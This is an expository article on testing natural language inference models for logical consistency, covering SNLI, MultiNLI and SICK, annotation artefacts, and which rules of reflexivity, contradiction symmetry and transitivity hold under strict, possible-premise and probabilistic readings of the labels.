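# Testing entailment models for logical consistency: reflexivity, symmetry of contradiction and transitivity

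## Entailment models and what a consistency test asks

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what the truth of one sentence, the premise, implies about the truth of another, the hypothesis. Older work calls this task recognising textual entailment. An entailment model, or NLI model, takes the premise and hypothesis in that order and returns one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either true or false. Researchers usually judge such a model by its accuracy, which is how often its labels match the ones human annotators chose. A consistency test instead checks whether the model's labels on related pairs of sentences can all be right together.

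Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, illustrated the labels in their instructions to the people who wrote their dataset. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." It entails "There are animals outdoors." It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", since the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because the dogs may not be puppies and there may not be a stick. The order of the sentences matters. "There are animals outdoors" does not entail "Two dogs are running through a field", because the animals could be cows.

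E(a,b) means that a model labels the pair with premise a and hypothesis b as entailment, C(a,b) that it labels the pair as contradiction, and N(a,b) as neutral. These are the model's answers, which may be wrong.

### The datasets

The dog example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). SNLI has 570,152 pairs, which made it about a hundred times larger than earlier collections of its kind and large enough to train neural networks on. Bowman and colleagues hired about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a photo's caption but not the photo itself, and wrote three new captions for the photo: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The photo tied both sentences in a pair to one scene. Bowman and colleagues point out that without a shared scene, nobody can settle the label when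 the premise is "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis is that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The two sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking.

For about a tenth of the pairs, including all those in the test set, four more workers each chose a label. With the author's intended label, this made five votes, and any label with at least three became the gold label, the one that counts as correct. About 2% of these pairs had no such majority, and the standard evaluation leaves them out. All five votes agreed on 58% of the pairs. Some of the others are hard to judge. For example, when asked whether "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" entails that a happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella, three people chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the gold label is neutral.

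SNLI's photo captions are short and concrete, and by 2017 the best models were within a few percentage points of human accuracy on it. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore introduced MultiNLI, a harder set collected by nearly the same method. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres that include telephone calls, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Words such as "yesterday", "know" and "should", which are rare in captions, appear regularly in MultiNLI. Only five of the ten genres appear in the training data, so half of the test measures how well a model handles genres it was not trained on. Annotators agreed about as often as they had on SNLI.

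SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) is older and much smaller, with about 10,000 pairs. Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, started from 1,500 pairs of photo and video descriptions rather than asking people to invent a hypothesis for a given label. They simplified the sentences and rewrote each one in up to three ways, each with a predictable effect on its meaning. From "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" they made a sentence close in meaning (the turtle hunts for food), a negated sentence, and one that reuses most of the words to say that a fish is hunting for a turtle. They then paired the resulting sentences with one another and collected ten judgments on each pair, five in each order. The majority vote became the gold label. Collecting judgments in both orders is unusual, and it is directly relevant to any rule about swapping premise and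 hypothesis.

### Two kinds of system

Fine-tuned models have set most of the accuracy records on these datasets. Developers take a network already trained on large amounts of ordinary text and train it further on labelled pairs, typically from SNLI or MultiNLI. In the standard design, called a classifier, the network receives both sentences and computes one score per label. The softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the most probable label is the model's answer. Training raises the probability of the annotators' label. According to the survey of earlier results in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026), the largest version of BERT, from 2018, reached 86.7% on MultiNLI this way, and DeBERTa later reached 91.1%. T5, which writes out the label as text, reached 92.2%.

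The alternative is to ask a general language model. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, gave six models from the Llama and Mistral families the two sentences and a list of lettered options, and took the most probable letter as the model's answer. With no solved examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on nearly every dataset. One example helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at around ten. The best models then scored between 80 and 90% on some datasets, but none passed 70% on Adversarial NLI, whose makers wrote it to defeat the models of its day. These results are for models of 2024, before any training to follow instructions. Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-3 was the only major language model whose release paper included an NLI score, and Dikaios and colleagues still called such reports scarce in November 2026, so the published accuracies are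 for models well behind the strongest current systems.

Fine-tuned entailment models are also regularly used to check other models' output, with the source document as premise and the generated text as hypothesis. In the system described in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026), a language model splits a generated text into single claims, and a DeBERTa classifier compares each claim with passages of the source. The system flags the whole text if the evidence of contradiction outweighs the evidence of support for even one claim. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) describes similar checks on medical summaries and cautions that entailment is not the same as factual support. Such a checker combines many labels on related pairs into one verdict, so it matters whether those labels are consistent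 with one another.

### What accuracy measures

Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model's label matches the gold label. It treats each pair separately. If a model correctly labels a pair as a contradiction, its answer with the two sentences swapped doesn't affect its score unless the swapped pair is also in the test set.

A model can also get a high score without comparing the sentences. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It still labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI it labelled 52 to 54% correctly, compared with a baseline of about 35%.

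The explanation lies in how the workers wrote. A person who has to write a definitely false caption quickly will often negate something or say that the people in the photo are sleeping. Someone who needs a definitely true caption replaces "dog" with "animal" and "beach" with "outdoors", and an easy way to write one that might be true is to add a purpose or a cause. Wang, Sun and Xing (2018), in *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, describe this as confounding, because the label the worker is aiming for influences the wording of the hypothesis, and a model can then infer the label from the words without using their meaning. Researchers call such patterns annotation artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the SNLI instructions contributed, since the example with the two dogs contains "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick", and all three patterns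 recur throughout the data.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how strongly a word w gives away a label l by a simple proportion:

p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

Here count(w) is the number of times the word w occurs in hypotheses, and count(w, l) is the number of times it occurs in hypotheses with label l. When the three labels are equally common, a value near one third means that the word is uninformative. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports a value of exactly 1 for the two-word sequence "nobody is" in SNLI, which means that every hypothesis containing it is a contradiction. Few words or phrases predict a label that reliably, and even the most predictive words are not very frequent, so the 67% comes from many weak clues combined.

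Gururangan and colleagues tested whether three strong models of the time relied on this shortcut. They split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best model scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On the part of MultiNLI that shares its genres with the training data, the same model scored 87.6% on easy pairs and 64.1% on hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artefacts. The hard-pair scores are still far above chance, so the models did use the premise to some extent. Part of the gap may also reflect real knowledge of word meanings, since a model that has learned that "animal" is more general than "dog" will do well on easy pairs. The split therefore shows that accuracy overstates what these models could do, but not by how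 much.

How well a classifier can predict the label from the hypothesis alone depends on how the dataset was built. Poliak and colleagues ran this hypothesis-only test on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six, by far the most on SNLI. On SICK, where no one wrote hypotheses to fit a label, the classifier answered "neutral" every time and did no better than the baseline. But Marelli and colleagues report that one team in the original SICK competition could detect 86.4% of the contradictions just by checking for negative words. A dataset can therefore pass the hypothesis-only test and still contain shortcuts. The same caution applies to *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian culture, where language models that see only the hypothesis have F1 scores between 21 and 29%, below the chance level of 33%. F1 stays low for a model that gives nearly every pair the same label,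 and "neutral" is a natural answer when the premise is missing.

Accuracy can also understate a model's performance. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI pairs on which the largest Llama 3.1 model's answer differed from the gold label, and found some ambiguity in every one. In one case, 31 of 100 human annotators chose the model's answer. When accuracy is already high, a missing percentage point may therefore reflect debatable gold labels as easily as mistakes by the model.

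### Testing without correct answers

Because premise and hypothesis are both sentences, any sentence can go into either position. This makes it possible to check a model against itself, which Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, call testing its internal consistency. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, explain the idea with three sentences about a girl:

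- a: "The girl plays with a red ball."
- b: "The girl plays with a ball."
- c: "The girl plays."

Suppose a model accepts both short steps, from the red ball to a ball and from a ball to playing, so that E(a,b) and E(b,c), but gives the long step, from a to c, some label other than entailment. At least one of the three labels must be wrong, because if both short steps hold, the long one does too. In this example any reader can see which label is wrong, but the argument doesn't use that knowledge, so it works equally well for three sentences that no annotator has looked at. The method is attractive because it can find errors wherever there are sentences to pair, without gold labels, though it doesn't show which label in the group is wrong.

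Three such rules recur throughout the literature.

- Reflexivity: every sentence entails itself. For every a, E(a,a).
- Symmetry of contradiction: if one sentence contradicts another, the second contradicts the first. If C(a,b), then C(b,a).
- Transitivity: entailment chains. If E(a,b) and E(b,c), then E(a,c).

Whether each rule holds depends on what the labels mean and on whether the sentences describe the same situation. Where a rule does hold, a model that breaks it has made a mistake. But obeying the rules doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a model that answered "entailment" to every pair would obey all three and get about a third of SNLI right.

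The rules also differ in which faults they can expose. A model might rely entirely on the wording of the hypothesis. Given the premise "A boy in a large pool" and the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool", it answers contradiction because of the word "nobody", and the answer counts as correct when accuracy is measured. If the two sentences are swapped, nothing in the wording of the new hypothesis points to contradiction, so the model will probably give another label and break symmetry. It also breaks reflexivity, because it labels "Nobody is in a pool" as contradicting itself. But it can never break transitivity, because if the wording of c alone leads it to answer E(b,c), the same wording leads it to answer E(a,c) for any a.

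## Which rules are valid, and under which meaning of the labels

Minervini and Riedel listed five rules that they expected every entailment model to obey. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) keeps two of them and adds three about groups of three sentences, so the two papers contain eight different rules.

| Rule | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
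| Reflexivity | E(a,a) | "A man is sleeping on a sofa" entails itself. |
| Symmetry of contradiction | If C(a,b), then C(b,a) | "The dog is asleep" contradicts "The dog is running", so "The dog is running" contradicts "The dog is asleep". |
| Entailment excludes reverse contradiction | If E(a,b), then not C(b,a) | "The girl plays with a ball" entails "The girl plays", so "The girl plays" does not contradict "The girl plays with a ball". |
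| Neutral excludes reverse contradiction | If N(a,b), then not C(b,a) | "The man is on a sofa" is neutral towards "The man is wearing a hat", so "The man is wearing a hat" does not contradict "The man is on a sofa". |
| Transitivity proper | If E(a,b) and E(b,c), then E(a,c) | "A poodle is running" entails "A dog is running", which entails "An animal is moving", so the poodle sentence entails the animal sentence. |
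| Entailment, then contradiction | If E(a,b) and C(b,c), then C(a,c) | "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", so the train sentence contradicts the lunch sentence. |
| Neutral, then entailment | If N(a,b) and E(b,c), then not C(a,c) | "The woman is in a kitchen" is neutral towards "The woman is frying an egg", which entails "The woman is cooking", so being in a kitchen does not contradict cooking. |
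| Neutral, then contradiction | If N(a,b) and C(b,c), then not E(a,c) | "The woman is in a kitchen" is neutral towards "The woman is frying an egg", which contradicts "The woman is asleep", so being in a kitchen does not entail being asleep. |

The first five rows are the rules of Minervini and Riedel. The last four are the transitivity rules of Li and colleagues, who also use symmetry and whose Berlin example is one that a model got wrong. They justify symmetry on the grounds that a contradiction is two events that cannot happen together, and they justify the transitivity rules by appeal to "the label definitions". Blanck and colleagues object that papers on consistency usually leave those definitions out, so readers cannot check whether a rule follows from them. They therefore wrote out three possible definitions and worked out which rules hold under each.

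### Three readings of the labels

The most familiar candidate is the material conditional, the "if" of elementary logic. "If a then b", written a → b, is false only when a is true and b is false. Wang and colleagues define entailment as a → b, contradiction as a → ¬b (¬ means "not"), and neutral as the lack of any clear relation. Blanck and colleagues point out that no pair can then be neutral, because at least one of the two conditionals always holds. If a and b are both true, a → b holds and the pair is an entailment. If a is true and b is false, a → ¬b holds and the pair is a contradiction. If a is false, both conditionals hold, so the pair is both an entailment and a contradiction.

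The problem with the material conditional is that it depends only on whether the sentences are in fact true. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues give the pair "Albany is the capital of New York" and "Austin is the capital of Texas". Both sentences are true, so the first materially implies the second, although a reader of the first learns nothing about Texas.

The two other readings avoid this by considering every possible situation.

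| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | a is false or b is true | a is false or b is false | never |
| Strict | b is true in every possible situation in which a is true | b is false in every possible situation in which a is true | b is true in some of the situations in which a is true, and false in others |
| Possible-premise | as in the strict reading, and a is true in at least one possible situation | as in the strict reading, and a is true in at least one possible situation | as in the strict reading, or a is impossible |

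Annotators may use what they know about the world, so Blanck and colleagues suggest counting a situation as possible only if it is similar enough to the real one. Otherwise "There are Algerians in Paris" would not entail "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could have belonged to another country. Whether a rule is valid does not depend on exactly which situations count as possible, as long as the same ones count for every pair.

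Under the strict reading, a premise that cannot be true both entails and contradicts every hypothesis. If there is no situation in which a is true, then b is true in all such situations and also false in all of them. Korman and colleagues give the example of the premise that Oswego is and is not the capital of New York, which strictly entails that El Paso is the capital of Texas. A classifier has to return exactly one label, and the possible-premise reading always gives exactly one, since it makes an impossible premise neutral towards every hypothesis. This reading also fits SNLI, whose premises are captions of real photographs, so the scenes they describe must be possible. Blanck and colleagues cite a check by Feng and Hunter, who found no self-contradictory premise in a random sample of 1,000 pairs. The experiment by Blanck and colleagues also favours the possible-premise reading over the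 strict one as a description of what a trained model does.

Both readings sometimes conflict with intuition. Under either one, a hypothesis that cannot be false, such as "El Paso is the capital of Texas or it is not", follows from every premise, which Korman and colleagues also reject. Such sentences hardly ever occur among captions.

### Deriving the eight rules

The symbol □ means "in every possible situation", ◇ means "in at least one possible situation", and ∧ means "and". Strict entailment is □(a → b), and the possible-premise version is ◇a ∧ □(a → b).

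Under the strict reading, reflexivity is □(a → a), which holds for every sentence because a is true wherever a is true. The possible-premise reading also requires ◇a, so reflexivity holds for every sentence that could be true but fails for impossible ones such as "The man is standing and not standing".

For symmetry, it helps to restate contradiction. If b is false in every situation in which a is true, then there is no situation in which both are true:

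□(a → ¬b) is the same as ¬◇(a ∧ b)

Under the strict reading, C(a,b) and C(b,a) are the same statement, because the order of a and b makes no difference in ¬◇(a ∧ b). Under the possible-premise reading, C(a,b) is ◇a ∧ ¬◇(a ∧ b), while C(b,a) is ◇b ∧ ¬◇(a ∧ b). The first implies the second whenever ◇b holds, so symmetry fails only when the hypothesis is impossible. For example, "A man is in a kitchen" contradicts "A man is taller than himself", but if the sentences are swapped, the premise is impossible and the label is neutral. SNLI's writers rarely wrote impossible hypotheses. When they needed a false caption, they usually described another possible scene, such as pets on a couch. Symmetry holds for such pairs under the possible-premise reading too, so a model that breaks it is wrong under either reading.

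The rule that entailment excludes reverse contradiction is valid under the possible-premise reading but not under the strict reading. If E(a,b), b is true in every situation where a is true. The possible-premise reading guarantees at least one such situation, so a and b can be true together and b does not contradict a. The strict reading allows a to be impossible, and in that case the rule fails.

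If N(a,b) holds under the strict reading, some situation makes both sentences true, so C(b,a) is ruled out. Under the possible-premise reading, N(a,b) may hold just because a is impossible, and then C(b,a) holds for any possible b.

For a model that gives every pair exactly one label, these two exclusion rules add nothing to symmetry. If the model labels (b,a) as contradiction but (a,b) as entailment or neutral, it breaks symmetry when we start from (b,a) and one of the exclusion rules when we start from (a,b). Adding up violations of all three rules over both orders therefore counts each failure twice.

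The four transitivity rules hold under both readings without exception. Under the strict reading, the steps are:

- Transitivity proper: every a-situation (one in which a is true) is a b-situation, and every b-situation is a c-situation. So every a-situation is a c-situation.
- Entailment, then contradiction: every a-situation is a b-situation, and no b-situation is a c-situation. So no a-situation is a c-situation.
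- Neutral, then entailment: some situation makes both a and b true. Since b entails c, c is true there as well, so a and c can be true together and a does not contradict c.
- Neutral, then contradiction: some situation makes both a and b true. Since b contradicts c, c is false there, so a can be true without c and does not entail it.

Under the possible-premise reading, each rule needs only one more check. In the rules that begin with E(a,b), E(a,b) already includes ◇a, which carries over to the conclusion. In the rules that begin with N(a,b), if a is impossible, it neither entails nor contradicts anything under this reading, which is all that the conclusions require. Blanck and colleagues verified their results in K, the weakest standard modal logic, which makes almost no assumptions about possible situations.

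Three labels on three pairs can combine in 27 ways, and the rules given by Li and colleagues exclude six of them. If (a,b) and (b,c) are both entailments, the rules exclude two of the three labels for (a,c). They also exclude two if (a,b) is an entailment and (b,c) is a contradiction. Each of the two rules that begin with a neutral pair excludes one label. The other 21 combinations can all occur with ordinary sentences. For instance, if a contradicts b, any label on (b,c) is compatible with any label on (a,c). A model can therefore label a group of three sentences wrongly in many ways without breaking any rule.

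When every sentence a in a group could be true (◇a), the strict and possible-premise readings are equivalent, and all eight rules are valid. The choice between these readings matters very little for tests on ordinary descriptive sentences.

### Rules that look valid and are not

Entailment is not symmetric, because "Two dogs are running outdoors" entails "There are animals outdoors", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first. If the premise of an entailment is possible, swapping the two sentences gives entailment when they mean the same thing and neutral otherwise, but never contradiction.

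Neutral is not symmetric, even though "no clear relation" sounds like something that holds in both directions. A general sentence is neutral towards a more specific one that entails it. For example, "I bought 5 books" entails "I bought books", but "I bought books" is neutral towards "I bought 5 books". Wang and colleagues assume that neutral is symmetric, so when they test swapped pairs, they expect a model to be about as accurate on neutral pairs after the swap as before.

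Wang and colleagues give that counterexample themselves but keep the assumption, arguing that it holds in most cases. Their evidence is that swapping lowered the accuracy of most of their models by similar amounts on neutral and contradictory pairs. This evidence is weak because it relies on the behaviour of the models that the test is meant to evaluate. A model that relies on the wording of the hypothesis could lose accuracy on both kinds of pair whether or not the labels stay correct after the swap.

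If N(a,b) holds and a is possible, the two sentences can be true together, so C(b,a) cannot hold and the reverse label is entailment or neutral. The correct rule therefore adds the condition that b does not entail a, which makes the reverse label neutral. In practice, the premise must contain something that the hypothesis leaves open. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022) swap only contradictory pairs in SNLI for *BECEL*, a benchmark that tests language models for several kinds of consistency, because they could not be sure that SNLI's premises were always more specific than its hypotheses.

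The same benchmark contains a different mistake. Jang and colleagues wanted to test transitivity on existing SNLI pairs, but the transitivity rules need a sentence that is the hypothesis of one pair and the premise of another. In SNLI, the pairs only share premises. They therefore used the symmetry of contradiction to rewrite the rules, and arrived at this one:

if E(a,b) and C(a,c), then C(b,c)

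Let a be "A man is sleeping on a sofa", b "A man is on a piece of furniture" and c "The man is sleeping on a bed". Then a entails b, and a contradicts c, because the man cannot sleep in both places at once. But b does not contradict c. In fact, c entails b, because a bed is a piece of furniture. The rewriting fails because b is more general than a, so a sentence that contradicts a need not contradict b. Symmetry turns C(a,c) into C(c,a), but a contradiction between c and a followed by an entailment from a to b is one of the combinations from which nothing follows.

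E(a,b) and C(a,c) do imply the weaker conclusion that b does not entail c, because whenever a is true, b is true and c is false. Under the strict reading, this again requires a to be possible. In the example, the right label for (b,c) is neutral, which the benchmark's rule would count as a violation.

Jang and colleagues noticed that their rules did not apply to some of the items. They paid three annotators to judge each item and kept it only if at least two of the judgments complied with the rules, which left 2,375 items. This filter makes the test usable, because a model that breaks the rule on these items usually also contradicts people's judgments. But the test then requires human judgments, and the main attraction of a consistency test is that it doesn't need them.

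Some rules for pairs with a shared premise are valid. Jang and colleagues also use "if N(a,b) and C(a,c), then not E(b,c)", and Blanck and colleagues confirm that it holds under both the strict and the possible-premise reading. The rule "if E(a,b) and N(a,c), then N(b,c)" is stronger because it fully determines the label of the new pair. For example, if a man on a sofa may or may not be wearing socks, then a man on a piece of furniture may or may not be wearing socks. This rule also needs no new sentences.

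### The same-situation assumption

All these examples assume that "a man" in one sentence and "the man" in the next are the same person at the same moment. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva, in *Correcting Contradictions*, discuss a pair from SICK in which "A fearful little boy" is on a climbing wall in one sentence and on the ground in the other. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boy, but if they describe two boys, both can be true and the pair is neutral. *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models* (2015) makes the same point with an ogre that snores and an ogre that does not, and adds that many of the pairs SICK labels as contradictions are contradictory only if the two sentences share a referent.

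The alternative is to treat each "a boy" as possibly a new boy. Kalouli and colleagues considered relabelling SICK's doubtful pairs this way but decided against it, because nearly all of them would have become neutral. A contradiction would then usually require a general denial, such as "There is no man chopping a log with an axe". Bowman and colleagues foresaw the opposite problem if one always assumes a single event. "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" would contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because the two sentences describe different events. For SNLI, they therefore tied both sentences to one photograph. For SICK, Kalouli and colleagues compromised by assuming a single event only if each sentence describes a single action and the two are close enough in meaning. They admit that annotators may judge "close enough" differently.

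Two sentences on the same topic may still refer to different people. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) discusses a pair about a Mughal prime minister related to Nur Jahan. The sentences contradict each other if they are about one man, but the label is neutral if they are about two, since her father and her husband could both have held the office at different times.

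The choice of convention doesn't affect the rules if the same convention applies to every pair in a group. The sentences about the wall and the ground contradict each other in both orders if they describe one boy, and are neutral in both orders if they may describe two. Symmetry breaks only when someone assumes one boy for the first order and two for the second.

With three sentences, assuming a single person within each pair is not enough. Consider these:

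- a: "A woman is sitting and a man is standing."
- b: "A person is sitting."
- c: "A person is standing."

Suppose sentence a describes a woman and a man, and entails both b, which is true of the woman, and c, which is true of the man. If b and c are about the same person, b contradicts c. The rule for entailment followed by contradiction then implies that a contradicts c, even though a plainly entails c. The rule is valid only if the referents stay fixed across all three sentences, and annotators and models can't fix them because they see only two sentences at a time. A violation in such a group may therefore reflect a change of referent, with each label defensible on its own.

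The Berlin example also requires both sentences to describe the same moment, because John can travel to Berlin in the morning and have lunch there at noon.

Pronouns and "the" raise a related difficulty. Korman and colleagues ask whether "Angela Merkel is the Chancellor of Germany" entails "She is a German politician". It does if "she" refers to Merkel, and a reader who has just seen the premise will assume so. If the order is reversed, "she" comes first and refers to nobody in particular, so the same words no longer express the same claim, and the rules apply to claims. Blanck and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a sentence means the same thing in every pair, and that SNLI does not always satisfy this assumption.

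Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, studied what models learn from data labelled under the same-situation assumption, which they call reference determinacy. One of their examples from SNLI has the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators chose contradiction. If the two sentences could be about different roads, the label would be neutral.

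Chen and colleagues tested the effect on fact-checking by pairing claims with sentences retrieved from Wikipedia pages that were mostly about something else. They labelled 1,143 such pairs themselves: 905 neutral, 66 contradictions, 37 entailments and 135 too ambiguous to decide. A T5 model fine-tuned on five NLI datasets found nearly all the real contradictions, but only 16% of the pairs it labelled as contradictions really were contradictions. For Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with eight solved examples in the prompt, the figure was 37%. The test is harsher than ordinary use, because the pairs came from a pool that another NLI model had already labelled as entailment or contradiction. The results still show that these models tend to treat two sentences as describing the same situation when they don't.

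A symmetry test cannot detect when a model wrongly treats two unrelated sentences as being about the same subject. Such a model will label the sentences contradictory in both orders, which satisfies the symmetry rule even though both labels are wrong.

### If the labels mean "very likely" and "very unlikely"

The strict and possible-premise readings both take the word "definitely" in SNLI's instructions literally. MultiNLI's instructions are similar and describe an entailed sentence as "necessarily true or appropriate" whenever the premise is true. The older competitions in recognising textual entailment (RTE) required less certainty. NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guidelines for the seventh competition, gives the standard definition: a text entails a hypothesis if a typical human reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

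Korman and colleagues test the RTE definition with a raffle. "John entered a million-ticket raffle" makes it overwhelmingly likely that John lost, so under the RTE definition it entails "John lost the raffle". Under SNLI's definition, the pair is neutral because John may have won. The RTE definition also yields conclusions that cannot all be true, since the same reasoning applies to every ticket holder and one of them wins.

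Let P(b|a) be the proportion of situations with a true in which b is also true. To see the effect on the rules, suppose that a entails b if P(b|a) is at least 90%, contradicts b if it is at most 10%, and is neutral toward b otherwise.

Let a be "The man is in a park" and b "The man is juggling torches". Say that a is true in 100 situations, b in 2, and both in 1. Then

P(b|a) = 1/100 = 1%, but P(a|b) = 1/2 = 50%

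So a contradicts b, while b is neutral towards a, and symmetry fails. The two numbers are related by Bayes' rule:

P(a|b) = P(b|a) × P(a)/P(b)

Here a is 50 times as common as b, so the probability of b given a is 1%, while the probability of a given b is 50%. The gap is large whenever one sentence describes something much rarer than the other, as is often the case when a hypothesis adds detail to its premise.

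Symmetry of contradiction is a form of contraposition, the step from "if a, then not b" to "if b, then not a". *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) shows that this step is not probabilistically valid, because any probability for the first statement is compatible with any probability for the second. The proof allows premises whose probability is zero. If a and b both have positive probability, certainty in one direction gives certainty in the other, which matches the result for the possible-premise reading. But a probability short of certainty in one direction, however high, does not guarantee a high probability in the other.

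Kalouli and colleagues quote an earlier proposal by de Marneffe and others that two sentences contradict each other if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". This definition makes contradiction symmetric, because the order of the sentences doesn't affect how likely both are to be true. Taken literally, though, it also makes any two rare events contradictory. If the park and the torches occur together in one situation out of a million, they count as contradictory even though half of the torch jugglers are in parks.

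Chains of entailment fail more severely. For example, let a be "The animal is a penguin", b be "The animal is a bird" and c be "The animal can fly". Suppose 10 of 100 birds are penguins and the other 90 can fly. Every penguin is a bird, so P(b|a) is 100%. P(c|b) is 90%, so E(b,c) also holds. But no penguin can fly, so P(c|a) is 0% and a contradicts c. Raising the threshold doesn't help. If only one of the 100 birds is a penguin and the rest can fly, P(c|b) rises to 99% but P(c|a) is still 0%. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves that transitivity is not probabilistically valid.

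A simple bound shows when a chain is nevertheless safe:

P(not c|a) ≤ P(not b|a) + P(not c|b) × P(b)/P(a)

The doubt in the second step is multiplied by the ratio of b's frequency to a's. In the penguin example, there is no doubt in the first step and 10% in the second, and birds are ten times as common as penguins, so the bound is 100% and the chain gives no guarantee. If only one bird in a thousand were flightless, the bound would be 1%. Chaining near-certain inferences is therefore quite safe when each step broadens the category only a little, but not when a step to a much broader category is followed by a generalisation about it.

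The penguin example violates other rules too. Only 10% of the birds are penguins, so "The animal is a bird" (b) contradicts "The animal is a penguin" (a), even though a entails b. This violates the rule that if a entails b, b does not contradict a. If c is "The animal cannot fly", then a entails b and b contradicts c, but a entails c instead of contradicting it. The remaining rules fail in similar ways whenever the situations where a is true are exceptions among those where b is true, so only reflexivity holds out of the eight rules.

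The RTE definition also refers to what a human reader would infer, so transitivity can fail even when no probabilities are involved. Korman and colleagues accept that "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" entails "Some of the passengers died in the crash", because a writer who knew that everyone survived would have said so. But "All of the passengers survived" entails that most did. If an annotator accepts both entailments, transitivity implies that "All of the passengers survived" entails that some died, which is a contradiction.

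Korman and colleagues argue against transitivity using a long mathematical proof. They define entailment by what a typical reader would be justified in inferring. Each step of the proof may be obvious to anyone who reads the one before it, so each step entails the next. But a reader who saw only the axioms would not know how to reach the theorem and would not be justified in inferring it, so the axioms do not entail the theorem. Under the strict reading, entailment does not depend on what readers can work out, and the axioms entail the theorem.

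What counts as an error therefore depends on the labels a model was trained to give. Under SNLI's instructions, "The animal is a bird" is neutral towards "The animal can fly", so a model that produces the penguin chain has mislabelled the second step. A model trained on RTE's definition can give the same three labels and violate transitivity even though it has labelled every pair correctly.

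## Do human annotators obey the rules?

The rules apply to any set of labels, including the human labels that models learn from. SICK is well suited to checking them because its annotators judged every pair in both orders. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva checked the labels by hand in 2017 and found that contradiction was often not symmetric. Of SICK's 9,840 pairs, the annotators had labelled 611 as a contradiction in one order only. In 327 of these, the first sentence contradicts the second but the second is neutral towards the first. In 276 it is the other way round, and in the last 8 the first sentence entails the second while the second contradicts the first.

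These 611 pairs make up 6.2% of the corpus, but most pairs in SICK are not contradictions in either order and so could not break the rule. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva report in *WordNet for “Easy” Textual Inferences* that 1,424 pairs are contradictions in both orders. That makes 2,035 pairs with a contradiction in at least one order, and 30% of them are asymmetric. The rate is lower if we count labels instead of pairs. Each symmetric pair has two contradiction labels and each asymmetric pair has one, for a total of 3,459. So when the annotators said that a contradicts b, the swapped pair had a different label 17.7% of the time.

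### How consistent people can produce inconsistent labels

A different group of five annotators judged each order, and each label is the majority vote of its group, so this rate does not measure how often individuals contradict themselves.

Suppose that a pair is open to two readings, and that each annotator independently chooses contradiction with probability p and neutral otherwise, whatever the order. The probability M that at least three of five choose contradiction is

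M = 10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵

and the two majorities differ with probability 2M(1−M). If p is 90%, this happens for only 2% of such pairs. If p is 70%, it happens for 27%, and if p is 50%, for half of them. Asymmetric labels can thus arise even if every annotator would have given the same answer in both orders. This matters when people use SICK as a human yardstick. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), for instance, finds language models less asymmetric than these annotators, but it compares one model answering both orders with two separate groups of people.

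### What the annotators disagreed about

Most of the inconsistent labels came from indefinite phrases such as "a boy" or "a woman". The annotators saw one example of each label, but nobody told them that the sentences came from captions or whether the two sentences were about the same person. In one pair, one sentence says that an Asian woman in a crowd is carrying a black bag, and the other says that an Asian woman in a crowd is not carrying one. The majority chose contradiction in one order, as if there were one woman, and neutral in the other, as if there were two. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva looked more closely at 108 of the 611 pairs in *Textual Inference* and attributed 81 to indefinite phrases. They give no exact breakdown for the full set because many pairs have more than one problem.

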